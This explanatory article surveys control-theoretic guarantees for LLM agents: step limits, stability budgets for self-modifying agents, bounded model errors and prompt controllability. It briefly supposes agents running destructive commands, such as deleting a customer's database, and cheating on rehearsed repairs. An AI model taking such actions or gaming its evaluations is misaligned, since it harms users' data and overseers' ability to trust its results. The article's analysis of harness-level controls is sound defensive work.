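The affected projects make up only 0.7% of the total, but this is a minimum. Hou and colleagues found seven more cases that their program had missed, and they excluded agents that repeat themselves in ways the source code doesn't reveal. But they confirmed only that the code allows endless loops, and didn't show that these loops had occurred in use.

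Lyapunov's argument works for any agent with a step limit. V is the number of steps left, which falls by one per turn whatever the model writes, so the run must end, though it may end with all 12 tests still failing.

### How much can an agent change at once?

Proving that an agent reaches its goal is harder, especially if the agent can change the control system while it runs. Eslami and Yu divide such agents into five levels, each of which includes the abilities of the levels before it.

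| Level | What the agent can change | Example for a heating system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Applies a fixed rule |
| 2 | Its memory and settings | Adjusts how strongly it reacts to an error |
| 3 | Which controller or tool it uses | Switches between two heating programs |
| 4 | How the parts connect | Adds an estimator between sensor and controller |
| 5 | The goal and the design | Decides to save energy instead of holding 65°F |

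Every added power can make the system unstable. To combine the effects, Eslami and Yu use a distance V that shrinks at a rate γ when the agent leaves the control system alone. They prove that the system approaches its goal if

γ > L₁ρ + L₂η + βτ + (ln ν₁)/T₁ + (ln ν₂)/T₂.

Here ρ is how fast the agent adjusts its settings, η is how fast it changes its goals or design, and τ is the total delay. T₁ is the average time between changes of controller, and T₂ is the average time between rearrangements of the parts. A change of controller can multiply V by up to ν₁, and a rearrangement can multiply it by up to ν₂. The constants L₁, L₂ and β convert speeds and delays into lost stability. Eslami and Yu call this a *stability budget*, because an agent that uses more of γ on one kind of change has less left for the others.

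The switching terms account for the possibility that two controllers are each stable but still fail if the agent alternates between them too quickly. In the paper's example, γ is 0.609 per second and a switch can multiply V by 2.2. V then needs (ln 2.2)/0.609 ≈ 1.3 seconds to shrink back, so the average time between switches must be longer than that. Adjusting settings or adding delay increases the required time.

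Eslami and Yu simulated one case with slow changes and one with fast changes. Each switch in these simulations changed the controller and the arrangement of the parts together, so a single term covers both.

| | γ | Adjusting settings | Delay | Switching | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow changes | 0.609 | −0.120 | −0.075 | −0.197 | +0.217 |
| Fast changes | 0.609 | −2.800 | −0.500 | −1.971 | −4.662 |

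The first system settled and the second went out of control. This agrees with the theory but is a weak test of it, because the two cases are so far apart. Eslami and Yu call the sign of the margin a reliable early warning of instability, but their theorem proves only that a positive margin is safe, so a system with a negative margin may still be stable. The simulations also used simple formulas, not a language model, to adjust settings and switch controllers.

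The paper offers a practical rule for preventing rapid switching. The agent scores the two controllers against each other and switches only when the score favours the other one by more than a margin h. The score must therefore move by 2h between switches, and if it can change by at most M per second, switches are at least 2h/M seconds apart. A harness could use the same rule to stop a programming agent from abandoning a half-finished repair whenever another repair looks slightly better.

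Nobody knows the constants in the budget for a language model, and Eslami and Yu acknowledge that these may be hard to establish. They also leave out the possibility that the agent misinterprets its inputs.

### Treating the model as an unreliable network

In Du and Chan's design, the language model only resets the parameters of a conventional controller. They borrow from the theory of control over unreliable networks, treating a slow response from the model as a delayed message, a failed call as a lost message, and a false output as a disturbance.

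The model's output is θ = θ* + δ, where θ* is the ideal set of parameters and δ is the error. The conventional controller should be *input-to-state stable*, which means that if the disturbance is bounded, the system eventually stays within a bounded distance of its goal.

For example, suppose a controller halves a shortage of servers at every step, while errors in the model's settings add at most 2 servers to it each time. Starting from 10, the worst case is 7, then 5.5, then 4.75, approaching 4. Even if the model is wrong at every step, the shortage will settle at about 4 or less. If the model stops making errors, the shortage shrinks to zero.

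Du and Chan conclude that if the controller has this property and the model's errors are bounded, the whole system stays within some distance of its goal. That distance grows with the size of the errors and the time between calls to the model. They describe this as "a design template, not a theorem", because each system needs its own proof.

The main obstacle is the assumption about errors. Du and Chan say that nobody can yet put a reliable bound on δ, partly because models can be confident when they are wrong. They call finding such a bound the most important open theoretical problem in the field. Even knowing the probability of a large error wouldn't be enough for a long-running system. If each call has an independent 0.1% chance of a dangerous error, the chance of at least one such error in 1,000 calls is 63%.

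An engineer can often get around this by limiting the output. If the harness rejects any setting below 2 or above 20 servers, the error can never exceed 18, whatever the model produces. This bound may still be too loose to keep the website fast.

The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on the model's role. In Du and Chan's survey, the strongest guarantees apply when a model writes a controller that engineers verify before anyone uses it. Guarantees are weaker when a model supervises a verified controller, and weakest when it issues commands directly. In that last case, the evidence for safety comes mostly from testing.

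### Do the assumptions hold for software?

Both theories describe the state as a set of numbers, with a meaningful distance between any two states. Free disk space can be described this way, but the contents of a configuration file can't. A count of failing tests is a number, but it can be a poor measure of distance from the goal. One program with 12 failing tests might need a single corrected character, while another with 12 might need a complete redesign.

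Du and Chan also assume that a small error in the model's output causes a small change in what the controller does. This is reasonable when the model sets a target of five servers instead of four, but it fails for many commands. For example, deleting `/var/lib` instead of `/var/log` can destroy a database.

Some theories of tool use need only a weaker kind of smoothness. *Sparsity Is Necessary* (Majumdar, 2026) studies how an agent can learn which tools are useful when only k out of M matter. Under certain assumptions, the data the agent needs grows in proportion to k log M, so going from 1,000 tools to a million with the same k only doubles it. One assumption is that small changes in how the agent scores its tools cause small changes in its average result. If the agent chooses tools at random according to their scores, this can hold even when some calls are disastrous. For example, if a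 call loses 100 points, making it 0.1 percentage points more likely lowers the average result by only 0.1 points. A good average therefore doesn't rule out a disastrous call, such as one that deletes a customer's database.

Finally, both theories need limits on how much harm an error or a change can do. A range check can set such a limit for a number, but a shell command has no natural range. The practical substitute is to restrict what the command can affect, such as by giving the agent read-only access to the database.

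### Can the right input produce any output?

A harness influences a model mainly through the text it supplies, so we might also get a guarantee by proving that the right text will always produce the right response. Control engineers call a system *controllable* if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to apply such ideas to language models.

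*Taming AI Bots* (2023) calls a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some prompt will almost certainly lead the model to that sentence within a fixed number of steps. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) examines which outputs a model can be made to produce by adding a few tokens to a given text. In tests of three models, including Falcon-40b, adding four or fewer tokens could turn some of the least likely next tokens into the most likely one.

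*GenCtrl* (2026) uses samples to estimate which outputs a model can reach, and puts an upper limit on the probability that the estimate is wrong. It finds that current models are "seldom controllable on simple tasks". This is compatible with the earlier result, because finding an input that forces one particular word is much easier than getting any desired output from any starting point.

These results suggest that agent designers can't count on finding a prompt that will always make the model do the right thing. They also can't treat a very unlikely output as impossible, since a few unusual tokens in a web page might make it likely. If a command must never run, the harness has to block it after the model writes it.

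### Which guarantees survive

The guarantees that carry over to software agents depend on the code around the model, so they hold even if the model behaves badly.

| Method | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on steps, time or spending | The run ends | The agent may not have finished the task |
| Restricted actions | The agent never takes a blocked action | It can do harm with the actions it still has |
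| Verified inner controller | The plant stays stable within the allowed settings | The model may choose a poor target |
| Checking the output before use | The output meets the written specification | The specification may leave something out |

There is generally no guarantee that an agent will reach its goal from every starting point or recover from every disturbance of a given size. An exception is a small, fully specified task in which ordinary code can check every state and allow only actions that bring the agent closer to the goal, but such code could usually do the task without a language model.

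An operator can therefore guarantee that an agent repairing a web service will stop within 50 turns and never delete a backup, but not that it will restore the service. The best evidence that it will is its record on similar repairs. If it restored the service in 95 of 100 rehearsed outages, and someone checked that it hadn't cheated, its true success rate is probably between 89% and 98%. That estimate applies only to outages like those rehearsed.
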